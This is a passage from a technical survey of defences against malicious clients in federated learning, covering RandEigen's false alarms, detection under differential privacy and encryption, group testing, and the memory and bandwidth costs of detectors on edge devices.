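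The method had little effect on accuracy in most tests. But with 30% of clients malicious on TinyImageNet, a larger image dataset, it lowered Bulyan's accuracy by 5 to 7 points under three of the four attacks. Under the fourth, training failed with or without the projection. The method also cannot speed up the median or the trimmed mean, because the projection mixes the parameters that those rules treat separately.

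### What a projection can hide

A random projection uses every part of the model, but it adds random error that can hide an attack detectable from the exact inner products.

In the final-layer attack from the introduction, a malicious client shifts 5,130 parameters by 3σ each. If ten clients make the same shift, it adds 9 × 5,130σ², or about 46,000σ², to the inner product of any two of their updates. Inner products between honest updates vary by chance by about √d·σ², or 3,300σ², so the ten attackers stand out clearly. After projection to k = 1,620 numbers, the chance variation grows to d/√k·σ², or about 270,000σ², which is nearly six times the amount the shift adds.

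Projection still hides the attack when all ten attackers are considered together. They raise the leading eigenvalue of G by about 0.4 million σ². Without projection, the eigenvalues of honest updates lie between about 10.9 and 11.1 million σ², so the increase is obvious. After projection, these eigenvalues range from about 6 to 17 million σ², so the increase no longer stands out. These figures assume independent noise, but they show that a projection accurate to 10% can be too coarse when the attack changes distances by much less than that.

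The lemma that Lee and colleagues rely on protects distances between pairs of updates, whereas a filter depends on the variance along every combination of them. Zuo and colleagues use a stronger theorem that covers all combinations, and it asks for a much larger k:

k ≥ 18·(n + 2·ln(2/δ))/error²

Here δ is the probability of failure. For 100 clients and a 1% chance of failure, k must be about 8,000 for an error of 50% and 199,000 for an error of 10%. This k is always larger than n, so under this theorem a dense projection never needs fewer operations than the exact inner products.

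Lee and colleagues prove that each of RandEigen's removal probabilities is within 0.11 of its value without projection. This bound fails with a probability of at most 8/d^0.225, which is 21% for the running example. The actual failure rate may be much lower, but the proof does not establish that.

### Honest clients that the filter removes

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy, attack success and running time, but not false alarms. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) used RandEigen independently in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, and their results include figures on ordinary clients removed by the filter. They fine-tuned language models with 30 clients, of whom two, five or nine trained on machine-generated text with a hidden statistical pattern. The filter treated these clients as outliers. Between 48% and 54% of the clients it removed were ordinary,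 close to the one-for-one ratio in the five-update example. With nine clients training on the patterned text, it removed about eight of them and about as many of the 21 ordinary clients, a false-alarm rate of nearly 40%.

The filter also removes clients when no update stands out. Each pass always removes the farthest update and removes each of the others with a probability proportional to its distance. If the distances of 100 honest updates follow a bell curve, the first pass removes about 29 of them. The leading eigenvalue is then unlikely to stay within 0.001% of its old value, so the server will probably run another pass. With ε set to 0.1, two or three passes would leave about 50 updates or fewer. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, all 30 clients trained on generated text and the unusual ones barely differed from the rest. The filter removed nearly 40% of the clients in each round,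 almost at random.

The false alarms had little effect on the models. In the worst comparison that Huang and colleagues report for RandEigen, the loss was 0.34% higher than with plain averaging. As with the autoencoder detectors, the false alarms could still have been harmful in other ways.

### What the guarantee covers

The proof for RandEigen assumes that fewer than one in twelve updates are malicious, or at most eight of 100. The experiments with 20% and 33% malicious updates exceed that limit, so they are evidence about the particular attacks tested. The proof also bounds only the average result over the filter's random choices.

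Lee and colleagues also assume that honest updates are stable, meaning that the mean of any large subset is within √20·s (about 4.5·s) of the mean of all of them, where s is the largest standard deviation. Every set of points meets this condition, because removing up to five twelfths of a set moves its mean by at most 0.85·s. Heterogeneous data therefore satisfy the assumption too, but they increase s and, with it, the permitted bias.

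The limit on the bias is

√20·(2/ε + 2)·s

The bound is 116·s for ε = 1/12 and about 900·s for ε = 0.01, so it becomes looser when there are fewer attackers. In the running example with independent noise, s is about 350σ because there are so few updates for so many parameters. The bound is then about 40,000σ, far above the 460σ that ten attackers could add to the median. This is an upper limit, not the expected damage, but it means that for an operator with 100 clients, the case for RandEigen over the median rests on the experiments rather than the guarantee.

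Lee and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not cover attacks that could do harm without adding much bias in any one round. The slow attack that Karimireddy and colleagues analysed is an example, because RandEigen keeps no record of earlier rounds.

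## Detection when updates are noised or encrypted

The detectors described so far all read individual updates, which can reveal the data that clients trained on. To prevent this, operators can have clients add random noise to their updates or encrypt them, but both measures also hide malicious updates.

### What an update reveals

The output-layer formula from the section on PCA shows how an update leaks data. For one image, the gradient is (p_k − y_k)·h for the weights of output node k and p_k − y_k for the node's bias. A server that receives both can divide the first by the second to get h, the image's features. It can also read the label, because p_k − y_k is negative only at the labelled class's node. In the earlier dog photograph example, this difference was −0.3 at the dog node and positive everywhere else.

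Real updates mix many images and training steps, which blurs these traces without removing them. *Lancelot* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) discusses attacks that reconstruct training data from shared gradients, and *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) discusses attacks that test whether a given record was in a client's data. Detectors that look for flipped labels in the output layer use the part of the update that reveals labels most directly.

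### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on one person's data. A randomised procedure A satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely. This limit rises to 2.7 times at ε = 1, 148 times at ε = 5, and about ten trillion times at ε = 30, which is so high that it guarantees almost no privacy.

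Clients usually shorten any update longer than a limit C to length C, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation z·C to every parameter. A larger z gives stronger privacy, and strong protection for a single update requires a z of about 1 or more. Gaussian noise satisfies a slightly weaker version of differential privacy.

In the running example, the noise vector has a length of about z·C·√d = 3,317·z·C. At z = 0.0001, the noise is about a third as long as the longest permitted update. At z = 1, it is about 3,317 times as long, and averaging the updates of 100 clients shortens it only tenfold.

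Noise also makes distances between updates less useful for detection. Flipping the sign of an update of length C changes its squared distance from a similar honest update by up to 4C². Noise makes that squared distance fluctuate by about 9,400·z²·C², so it hides the flip once z exceeds about 0.02. Lower noise levels hide attacks that change the distance less.

If clients trust the server with their raw updates, it can run the detector on them before adding noise to the average. When clients add the noise themselves, the server has to look for attacks in the noised updates, and a malicious client can skip or change the noise.

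### An autoencoder under differential privacy

*Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Alonso and Alishahi, 2024) tests how noise affects detection by reconstruction error. In the proposed design, the server screens clients' noised contributions, but in the experiment the autoencoder screened MNIST images, some of them altered slightly to make a classifier fail. A federated server never sees its clients' images, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting malicious updates.

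They varied ε from 0.1 to 30 and added 500 to 5,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones. For ε up to 1, reconstruction errors fluctuated too much to use. The detector instead measured how accurately the autoencoder reproduced batches of 200 images, and discarded a whole batch if accuracy fell 0.2 below the level for clean data, which was only about 16%. For ε of 5 or more, it discarded individual images whose loss was more than 0.03 above the clean level.

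The table gives the share of poisoned images that the detector found, then the share of clean images that it discarded by mistake.

| Poisoned images | ε from 0.1 to 1 | ε from 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% / 50.8% | 94.8% / 36.1% |
| 1,500 | 10.6% / 84.0% | 95.3% / 45.8% |
| 3,000 | 100% / 100% | 93.7% / 43.6% |
| 5,000 | 100% / 99.6% | 98.9% / 38.5% |
| Average | 77.7% / 83.6% | 95.7% / 41.0% |

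With strong privacy, the detector discarded clean images more often than poisoned ones, so on average it did worse than discarding images at random. It scored perfectly with 3,000 and 5,000 poisoned images only because it discarded almost everything. Its one apparently good result, with 500 poisoned images, probably comes from about three batches. The detection rates change in steps of 200 images, which suggests that the poisoned images were grouped in their own batches.

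With weak privacy, the detector separated poisoned images from clean ones but still raised many false alarms. At ε = 30 with 500 poisoned images, it found 97.6% of them but also discarded 26.9% of the clean images, so only about 15% of the images it discarded were poisoned.

Alonso and Alishahi conclude that the autoencoder is unreliable until ε reaches 5. The reconstruction accuracy jumped at about that point, but they report no detection rates between 1 and 5, and they also changed the detection rule there. The detector might start to work anywhere in that range.

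Later work on language models suggests that noise low enough for training to work may be too low to protect clients. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, a 2026 study of dishonest servers, z = 0.0001 was the largest noise multiplier at which federated training stayed stable, and 0.0005 did substantial damage. Noise at the stable level, even combined with secure aggregation, did not stop a server from reconstructing enough client text to poison the model. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) studies the simpler task of private counting, where errors also fell as ε grew, with or without an attack.

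### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation hides individual updates without adding noise to the result. Suppose two clients have updates of 7 and 12 for one parameter, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The clients agree on a random number between 0 and 99, say 58, which the server does not know. Client 1 adds it and sends 65. Client 2 subtracts it and sends 12 − 58 = −46, which wraps around to 54. The server adds 65 and 54 to get 119, which wraps around to 19, the correct sum.

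The server learns nothing else, because every mask was equally likely and client 1 could have sent 65 whatever its update was. If client 2 is malicious and replaces its 12 with 50, the server gets a sum of 57 and cannot tell which client caused the increase. Running a detector on client 1's masked value of 65 would not help, because that value depends on the random mask and reveals nothing about the update.

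With more clients, each pair shares a mask, so 100 clients need 4,950 masks per parameter. *Poison to Detect* (2025) points out that the masks cancel only over the full set of participants. The server therefore could not simply leave a client's number out of the sum, even if it learned from another source that the client was malicious.

In 2019, Li and colleagues said their autoencoder approach applies to updates with additive masks, noised updates and updates inside trusted hardware. They presented only the unencrypted case and left masking and differential privacy to a fuller version. An autoencoder given masked weights receives random numbers, so the approach would need one of the additions below for masked updates.

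### Proving that an update is short enough

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client show that a statement about a number is true without revealing the number. Clients can use one to prove that their encrypted updates are within a length limit. The server then learns the sum of the updates and which clients failed the check.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) lets a single server check encrypted updates without seeing them individually. Each client encrypts its update with its own key, proves that the update is within set limits, and splits the key among a committee of 512 other clients. The server adds up the encrypted updates that pass. The committee returns only enough information to reconstruct the sum of the keys, which decrypts the sum of the updates but no individual update.

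For a model of about 16,000 parameters, a client needed about 15 seconds on one thread of a laptop processor and sent 660 KB, ten times the size of the plain update. Each additional client added about 15 milliseconds of server time. With 1,000 clients, a complete aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds in simulations, most of it spent waiting for slow clients. ACORN-robust, an earlier system with the same guarantees, took at least 203 to 341 seconds because it needs 9 to 13 exchanges with clients instead of three.

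Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a client in the running example would compute for almost three hours per round. It would also upload about 350 MB, because the encrypted update takes 32 bytes per parameter and the rest of the message hardly grows with model size.

The proofs can be small. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a proof about an update's length takes up 8.1 kB. Most of the overhead comes from producing the proofs, which is why practical systems keep the statements they prove simple, according to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026). *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a client device takes 800 milliseconds to produce a proof, which takes 12 milliseconds to check, and that aggregation time rises from 1.2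 to 3.4 seconds per round. That system rejected every poisoned update when 10% of clients were malicious, so the simulated attackers must have broken the rule being proved. An attacker who followed the rule would pass.

A length limit stops model replacement. If 10 of 100 equally weighted clients are malicious and every update has a length of at most B, together they can add at most 0.1·B to the mean. The limit does nothing against sign flipping or Little Is Enough, because their updates have ordinary lengths. Ma and colleagues call a length limit a first line of defence and accept that sophisticated attacks evade it.

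More elaborate proofs can show that a detector's decision was computed correctly. *ByzSFL* (2025) uses a proof that the aggregation weights are correct, and reports a hundredfold speedup over earlier robust methods for encrypted updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server proves to outsiders that it computed each client's cosine similarity correctly and applied the threshold. This protects clients from a server that cheats, for example by excluding honest clients.

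### Computing scores on encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Someone still has to decrypt the detection scores, and existing systems differ in how they divide the power to do so.

In Lancelot, a trusted key centre holds the decryption key. The server computes the distances between encrypted updates and sends these distances to the centre, which decrypts and sorts them. The centre returns an encrypted list with a 1 for each client to keep and a 0 for each client to drop. The server multiplies each update by its entry in the list and adds up the results without learning which clients were dropped. The centre sees the distances and the combined model. If the server and the centre worked together, they could decrypt every client's update.

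The table shows how long the distance-based rules took on graphics processors for ResNet-34, which has 21 million parameters. The median here is a variant that picks clients by distance.

| Rule | Clients | No encryption | Standard encryption library | Lancelot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 30 s | 11,560 s | 548 s |
| MultiKrum | 50 | 41 s | 334,631 s | 14,185 s |
| Median | 100 | 81 s | 952,216 s | 44,624 s |

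Lancelot is more than 20 times as fast as the standard library, but 100 clients still take over 12 hours. The time grows roughly with the number of pairs of clients, at 9 to 12 seconds per pair, so the method is tolerable for ten hospitals but far too slow for a hundred phones.

PRoVeFL needs no key centre. Two or more servers share the power to decrypt, and all of them must cooperate to do it. Each client multiplies its update by the same random factor r, which stays encrypted. The servers compute the differences between clients' updates under encryption, decrypt the results together and sort the decrypted values. Sorting works because multiplying every value by r does not change their order.

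The servers learn more than the sum. If three clients have values of 2, 3 and 5 for a parameter and the scaling factor r is 7, the decrypted differences are 7 and 14. Without knowing r, the servers can tell that the second gap is twice the first. For the trimmed mean, they also see which client has the larger value. Kasyap and colleagues argue that a single server learns nothing beyond these scaled values, but the values cover every parameter that the rule compares, so they reveal the pattern of each difference between clients. Lancelot's key centre sees much less, only one distance per pair of clients.

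K-means and density clustering also give the same groups when all the data are multiplied by the same number, so clustering detectors can run on the scaled values. Kasyap and colleagues describe how to do this for MESAS, a detector that combines six statistics with clustering. An autoencoder trained on ordinary updates would not work, because the unknown scaling factor changes the reconstruction error. Kasyap and colleagues also exclude rules whose thresholds depend on the unscaled data.

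The overhead depends heavily on the rule. For 100 clients and a model of 100,000 parameters, the communication came to:

| Rule | Communication |
|---|---|
| Length check | 0.005 GB |
| FLTrust (similarity to an update that the server trains on clean data) | 0.26 GB |
| Trimmed mean | 2.3 GB |
| Krum | 13.0 GB |

The 100 updates would take up 0.04 GB without encryption. FLTrust needs much less computation than Krum because it compares each client's update with one reference instead of with every other client's.

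In a test with 100 clients, 500,000 parameters and a limit on the size of each parameter, each client needed 0.73 seconds and sent 20 MB, compared with 2 MB for a plain update. Each of the two servers needed 1.8 seconds. ELSA, an earlier two-server system, needed 23 seconds and 258 MB per client, and 17 seconds per server. The newer system is faster, but its operator has to find servers that will not collude, which Ma and colleagues consider rarely realistic when one organisation runs them all.

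*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* describes another system in this family, PEAR, which computes similarities on encrypted updates and uses them as weights.

### Running the detector in trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Clients encrypt their updates so that only this program can decrypt them. The program runs the detector and releases only the combined model and, if the operator wants it, the list of flagged clients. Any detector can run this way, including autoencoders and isolation forests, because the program works on the decrypted updates.

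Li and colleagues mention this option but did not test it, so they report no overhead figures. The protected memory may be too small to hold complete updates. The running example's 100 complete updates take up 4.4 GB, while their 3,000-number surrogate vectors take up 1.2 MB. Clients also have to trust the hardware's maker and the program running in the protected memory.

### Testing groups of clients

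A server can also score the summed updates of small groups of clients. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapted this idea from group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples. Each client belongs to one or more overlapping groups, and secure aggregation gives the server only the sum for each group.

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. If only the first group looks malicious, client 2 is probably honest because the second group looks clean, so the suspects are clients 1 and 4. With more groups, the server can narrow the list further.

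Xhemrishi and colleagues tested 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four. For each group's combined model, the server computes the accuracy on 100 validation images and the first principal component of the last layer. It clusters the groups with K-means, treats the most accurate cluster as clean and infers which set of malicious clients best explains the result. The researchers prove that no combination of the eight group sums isolates fewer than four clients, so the privacy equals that of secure aggregation with four clients instead of 15.

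On CIFAR-10, malicious clients relabelled horses as deer. With five of the 15 clients malicious, the final model mistook 38.4% of horses for deer without a defence and 25.2% with a geometric median, which can also run under secure aggregation. With FedGT, the rate was 5.3% under one decoding rule and 18.6% under another. However, the more effective rule excluded too many honest clients, and the model's overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% without a defence. On a set of skin images with very uneven data, the corresponding accuracies were 54.9% and 60.3%.

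The test round needs about twice the communication of an ordinary secure round. The server ran the test only once, so it added at most about 7% to communication over 30 rounds. The geometric median needs three times the normal communication in every round.

The test misses a client that behaves well until the test is over. The masks also do not force a client to send the same update to each of its groups. Xhemrishi and colleagues consider only attackers who corrupt their data, and such attackers would not send different updates to different groups.

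How much a server can detect depends on group size. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, a random group of four has a 65% chance of containing none of them, while a group of 20 has a 10% chance. When nearly every group contains an attacker, the server can no longer use the results to tell honest clients from malicious ones.

### Which reductions are cheap under encryption

Because homomorphic encryption supports addition and multiplication, a server has to approximate a comparison, such as "is x larger than y?", with a long chain of multiplications. Each multiplication adds error to the encrypted number, so the server can chain only a few before it needs larger encrypted numbers or a refresh that takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues limited the chain to three multiplications in their experiments, which is why they send the sorting to the key centre.

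| Step | What it requires on encrypted numbers |
|---|---|
| Sampling parameters | No arithmetic |
| Projection onto known directions | Multiplication by known numbers, then addition |
| Length, distance, inner product | One multiplication of encrypted numbers per parameter, then addition |
| Minimum, maximum, L1 norm, sparsity | At least one comparison per parameter |
| Autoencoder | Multiplications and comparisons in several successive layers |
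| Isolation forest | A comparison at every split of every tree |

In Armadillo, for 16,000 parameters, proving the linear relation between an update and its encrypted form took 0.7 seconds, while proving that every parameter was within its limit took 5.8 seconds.

The 2019 autoencoder has only 192 hidden units, so it needs few comparisons. But these units are in four layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Even if the server replaces each comparison with a single multiplication, the five layers of weights, four layers of hidden units and final squaring require at least ten multiplications in sequence.

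An isolation forest needs many more comparisons when updates are encrypted. A program normally follows one branch at each split, but with encrypted numbers the server cannot see which branch is right and has to evaluate them all. For 100 trees grown from 256 points each, that means 25,500 comparisons per client instead of about 800. Several of the statistics that SecureFed-AI feeds to its forest, such as the L1 norm and sparsity, would also require comparisons for all 11 million parameters.

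A projection takes little computation only if it reduces each update to a few numbers. For 100 clients, the exact table of inner products from the section on filtering needs far fewer multiplications than a projection to 1,620 numbers, so it suits encryption better. Once the server has decrypted the table's 100 × 100 entries, it can run PCA, K-means or repeated filtering on ordinary numbers.

For autoencoders and forests, a practical compromise is to compute the short vectors under encryption, decrypt only those vectors and run the classifier on them. The server then learns the short vectors, and how much they reveal depends on the reduction. The 2019 detector's surrogate vector would expose a third of one layer for every client. A projection to two numbers would expose very little, but it would also give the classifier little information.

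## What detection costs in edge deployments

In an edge deployment, the clients are phones, cameras, sensors or gateways (small computers that link sensors to the internet). An intermediate server with modest computing power, perhaps a single-board computer in a factory, often averages the updates of nearby clients and passes the result to the central server. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which indoor cameras learn to recognise fire. The footage is too sensitive to collect, and the cameras have little upload bandwidth. A detector that runs easily in a data centre may need more computing resources than such machines have.

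### Who pays

The client uses its own resources to train the model and upload the update. A detector on the server doesn't add to this work, but if it flags the update, the training and upload are wasted. The intermediate server needs memory for the updates it receives and bandwidth to pass them on. The central server's operator pays for storage, computation and the people who maintain the detector.

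In *DART* (2025), training ResNet-18 on a batch of 64 small images took 0.39 seconds and 1.43 joules on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with a graphics processor. A client that makes five passes over 1,000 images trains on 80 batches, which at that rate takes 31 seconds and 114 joules. The upload takes longer, at 44 seconds. Encryption would add to the upload time, since uploads grew about 12 times in a test of *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) on a Raspberry Pi 4.

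### Memory and waiting

For plain averaging, the server keeps one 44 MB running sum, adds each update to it on arrival, and then deletes the update. A detector that compares updates with one another, or a filter that looks for the leading direction, has to keep all 100 updates, which take up 4.4 GB.

*Q-LocalAdam* (2026) describes experiments on two boards that an edge operator might use. The Raspberry Pi 5 had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the 100 updates. The Jetson Orin Nano had 8 GB, shared by its main and graphics processors, and the updates would take up more than half of it.

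The server can use dimension reduction to extract a 3,000-number surrogate vector (12 KB) from each update as it arrives, but it still has to keep the complete updates until it knows which ones to leave out. It could write them to a memory card, but reading 4.4 GB back at 100 MB/s would add 44 seconds to the round. Alternatively, it could judge each update on arrival, using a fixed length limit or a reference prepared before the round.

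Another way is to split the upload. Clients first send only their surrogate vectors, and the server decides which clients to accept. Only those clients then send complete updates, which saves flagged clients the full upload. The server checks that each complete update contains the 3,000 values the client sent earlier, which takes a buffer of one update. However, every client learns which parameters the server checks, and FLANDERS, the forecasting detector, failed badly once an attacker knew them.

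Comparing updates also lengthens the round. With plain averaging, the server can process updates as they arrive, stop at any time and use what it has. A detector that compares updates can finish only after the last one arrives. Rahman and colleagues timed MultiKrum at 4.1 seconds for 20 updates on a desktop processor. A round of 100 updates has 26 times as many pairs, so the same program would take almost two minutes. The operator can exclude slow clients to save time, but then the detector has fewer updates to compare, and the missing ones come mostly from people with old devices or poor connections.

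Argyrou and colleagues reduced several of these costs at once. They compressed updates up to tenfold with a small loss of accuracy, which would shrink the running example's 4.4 GB to as little as 440 MB. Their system rotates the role of coordinator instead of using a fixed server, so every machine that takes a turn needs enough memory for it. The coordinator's filter also uses data from past rounds, and it removed stealthy attackers that single-round filters missed. The rotating version matched a fixed server in accuracy and in how quickly it caught attackers. They ran it on six cloud machines, so the test shows that the protocol works over a network but gives little indication of its speed on cameras.

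### What false alarms cost

Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The table shows the results over 10,000 updates, or 100 rounds of the running example.

| Malicious updates | Malicious updates flagged | Honest updates flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100) | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% (10) | 9 or 10 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% (1) | 0 or 1 | 500 | 0.2% |

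At 1%, the detector raises 590 flags, of which 95 are correct. The 495 honest updates it discards took 22 GB of uploads, or six hours of transmission at 1 MB/s. Training them used about 57 kilojoules at 114 joules each, roughly the energy in one phone battery. That is a small loss when spread over 495 clients.

The loss matters more when it falls on the same clients every time. Honest clients with unusual data stand out round after round. FedMAST, the detector that tracks small shifts in a client's updates, rejected 69% of the honest updates from five sets of client data. Those clients use battery and bandwidth on a model that learns little from them.

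For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate must be below 1% when 1% of updates are malicious, and below 0.01% when 0.01% are. The clustering detectors that Dao and colleagues tested had false-alarm rates of 8% to 39%.

Kudrenko (2026), in *Method for Detecting Anomalous Local Updates and Isolating Malicious Participants*, proposes that servers in edge systems wait for several flags before excluding a client. The server scores each update by its distance from the collective pattern, adjusts the threshold over time, and keeps a running count of each client's anomalies. Kudrenko gives a worked example but no experiment. If false alarms were independent, excluding clients after three flags in a row would remove 86% of attackers and only about one honest client in 8,000. But they are not independent, because the same honest clients keep sending unusual updates. The count also requires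 clients to return, and phones in a large fleet rarely return.

### Calibration, records and appeals

Training a small detector takes little computation. A hundred passes over 10,000 surrogate vectors with the 2019 autoencoder need about 1.2 trillion multiplications, as many as training ResNet-18 on about 700 images. Producing the clean examples takes much longer. Running a full training session like a client's for each of 10,000 examples takes 87 hours on the Jetson. Li and colleagues instead recorded the weights after every training step, which would take about 65 minutes, but successive steps of one run vary less than the updates of 10,000 different clients. The operator has to repeat the work whenever the model's design changes.

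To set the threshold, the operator needs to know the false-alarm rate, and a low rate takes many updates to measure. If a detector raises no alarms on N honest updates, the operator can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/N. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 updates, or 30 rounds and 132 GB of uploads. For 0.01%, it takes 300 rounds and 1.3 TB. The operator also has to know that those updates are honest, and the rate may change as the model learns.

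Flagged clients may object, especially if the system pays them. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 590 flags above, the work would take 98 hours per 100 rounds. The reviewer cannot see the client's data, only the update, its score and the client's history. Keeping the 590 complete updates as evidence takes 26 GB, and those updates can reveal what the clients trained on. Their surrogate vectors take up 7 MB and reveal less, but may not be enough to settle an appeal.

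### An autoencoder above the edge servers

In a system with intermediate servers, the central server receives only averages and cannot score a single client directly. Gouge (2025), in *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, proposes a detector for this situation. In each round:

1. The system shuffles the clients into small groups, called cohorts, with one edge server each.
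2. Each edge server averages its cohort's updates and sends the average to the central server.
3. The central server runs every average through a variational autoencoder, which Gouge trained on averages from a run without attackers, and flags the cohorts with above-average loss.
4. It uses the record of flagged cohorts to work out which clients are malicious.

The server runs step 3 only if the losses are widely spread and the most extreme one lies much further from the mean than in the attack-free run. This avoids the main flaw of earlier mean thresholds, which flag a client even when nobody is attacking.

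The clients do no extra work. Each edge server needs only a 44 MB running sum, and the central server runs the autoencoder. Gouge did not measure time, memory or energy, but memory use is easy to estimate because the central server holds one average per cohort. The table shows this estimate for 100 clients, 30 of them malicious. The last column applies Gouge's removal rule, explained in the next paragraphs, when malicious and honest clients are mixed at random.

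| Clients per cohort | Central server holds | Honest clients who share a cohort with an attacker | Flagged rounds in a row before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 GB | 30% | 4 |
| 4 | 1.1 GB | 67% | 12 |
| 6 | 0.7 GB | 84% | 27 |

Larger cohorts save memory but make attackers harder to detect. A client that flips the sign of its update roughly cancels one honest client's update, so the average of a cohort of two is close to zero, while the average of a cohort of six keeps its normal direction and two thirds of its normal size.

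Gouge proposes two ways of singling out clients. In the scoring method, every client in a flagged cohort gains a point, every client in an unflagged cohort loses one, and the server removes clients whose score reaches a threshold t. To limit the chance of removing an honest client to p_m, Gouge sets

t = ln(p_m) / ln(p_c), rounded up

where p_c is the share of cohorts that contain an attacker when the attackers are spread as widely as possible. For 30 attackers in 50 cohorts of two, p_c is 0.6, so a limit of 1% gives a threshold of 10. With cohorts of four there are only 25 cohorts, and 30 attackers can reach all of them. Then p_c is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the formula gives no threshold. The table uses the chance that an honest client meets an attacker under random mixing, which always gives an answer. For cohorts of two, it allows removal after four rounds instead of ten.

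The other method uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that a client is malicious. It needs to know in advance the share of attackers and the autoencoder's precision and specificity (the share of clean cohorts that it leaves unflagged). Each flag multiplies the odds by precision/(1 − specificity), which is 19 if both are 95%. But an honest client in a cohort of four is flagged in about two thirds of rounds because of other clients in the cohort. If those flags are counted and the autoencoder is assumed to catch 95% of cohorts with an attacker, the factor should be about 1.5, so the published rule overstates the evidence against honest clients in larger cohorts.

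Gouge tested both methods on MNIST with 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, and cohorts of two, four, six or mixed sizes. Under sign flipping and additive noise, the model's accuracy was equal or close to that of a run without attackers. It was also higher than with a version of the 2019 autoencoder method that drops whole flagged cohorts. With cohorts of four, even a perfect detector would discard 67% of honest updates this way. The Bayesian method removed more attackers than the scoring method in many cases. Gouge does not report how many honest clients either method removed, the figure that the factor of 19 puts in doubt. It acknowledges that removal sometimes takes a long time.

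Edge servers could also run detectors on individual updates. A server with ten clients would hold 440 MB of updates, which a Raspberry Pi can manage, and would compare only 45 pairs. But six malicious clients would be a majority of its group. Each edge server usually serves one place, so an attacker who controls the devices in one building could control the whole group.

### FL-OA: sending the updates to an auditor

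A server can score updates more easily if it has clean data to compare them with, but it often has none. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigns the scoring to a second company that has clean data. The table shows how the work is divided.

| Machine | What it computes | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Local training, with two gradients per batch instead of one | Its update, to the task server |
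| Task server | The weighted average | The global model, to the devices and the auditor; all updates, to the auditor |
| Auditor | A reference update from its own clean data, and a trust score for every device | The scores and the rescaled updates, to the task server |

To score the devices, the auditor first rates every parameter j of every update u by

|u_j| + | |u_j| − med_j | / (med_j + ε)

Here med_j is the median size of parameter j across the devices, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The rating is high for parameters that are large and unusual. The auditor keeps the 30% of parameters with the highest ratings in each update and computes their cosine similarity with the reference update. This similarity is the device's trust score, or zero if it is negative. The auditor also rescales every update to the length of the reference, so that longer updates have no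 extra influence.

Zhang and colleagues timed the system with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 30 devices per round and updates of 41.8 MB. FLTrust keeps the clean data on the task server, and AlignIns also uses the signs of the parameters. FL-Auditor, an earlier system, uses an outside auditor.

| Method | Time per round | Peak memory, task server | Peak memory, auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4.07 min | 1,275 MB | none |
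| FLTrust | 4.09 min | 1,318 MB | none |
| Krum | 4.13 min | 1,279 MB | none |
| AlignIns | 4.11 min | 2,609 MB | none |
| FL-Auditor | 7.42 min | 1,317 MB | 1,366 MB |
| FL-OA | 7.54 min | 1,279 MB | 2,622 MB |

The three methods that ran on the task server added one to four seconds to the round, while FL-OA added three and a half minutes. Nearly all of FL-OA's delay was transmission time, since its 30 updates total 1,254 MB and take 200 seconds to send at 50 megabits per second. Zhang and colleagues tested links of 20 to 200 megabits per second between two servers about 12.5 km apart and also found delays of minutes.

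The system could avoid most of this traffic. The task server already has every update, so the auditor could send back only the scores and the length of the reference update, not rescaled copies. To cut traffic further, the auditor could send its reference update to the task server, which would then do the scoring. That would take one transfer of 41.8 MB, or about seven seconds at 50 megabits per second, and the auditor's data would stay where it is. The reference update could reveal something about that data, but so could the devices' updates, which FL-OA shows to the auditor in full.

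The memory figures understate how much extra memory detection needs. Thirty updates take up 1,254 MB, so the test program evidently kept all of them even for plain averaging, which needs only a running sum. The auditor uses 2,622 MB, about twice the size of the updates, because it also stores a rating for every parameter. With 100 devices, the same design would need about 8.7 GB, more than the Jetson has. In exchange, selecting parameters raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1 to 4 points when half of the devices were malicious.

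Devices compute a second gradient for each batch, which helps their updates agree. Zhang and colleagues found that this lengthened training but did not measure the energy it used. Each device trained on five batches per round, so the extra gradients would take about 7 joules per round, based on the Jetson measurements.

FL-OA's changes to local training also improve the model when there is no attack, so direct comparisons with other defences are misleading, as the FL-OA paper acknowledges. A fairer comparison is with the same training followed by plain averaging. On evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, with attackers who flip the signs of half their parameters, FL-OA reached 73.9% accuracy when half of the devices were malicious and 66.7% when 70% were. The same training with plain averaging reached 54.2% and 19.7%. This is good evidence that FL-OA's scoring works even when most devices are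 malicious.

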